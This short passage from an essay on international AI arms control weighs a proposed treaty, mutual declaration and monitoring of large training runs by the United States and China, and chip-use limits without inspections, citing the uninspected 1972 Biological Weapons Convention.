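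Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They hope leaders will change their minds as they come to understand the risk, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. This would give each side some warning and might be easier to accept, but it would not stop either from building a dangerous model.

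Governments could also agree to limit chip use without inspections. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. American officials accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections in 1972 partly because they doubted that biological weapons were useful. Few governments have that doubt about advanced AI, so each would have a strong reason to suspect the others of cheating.
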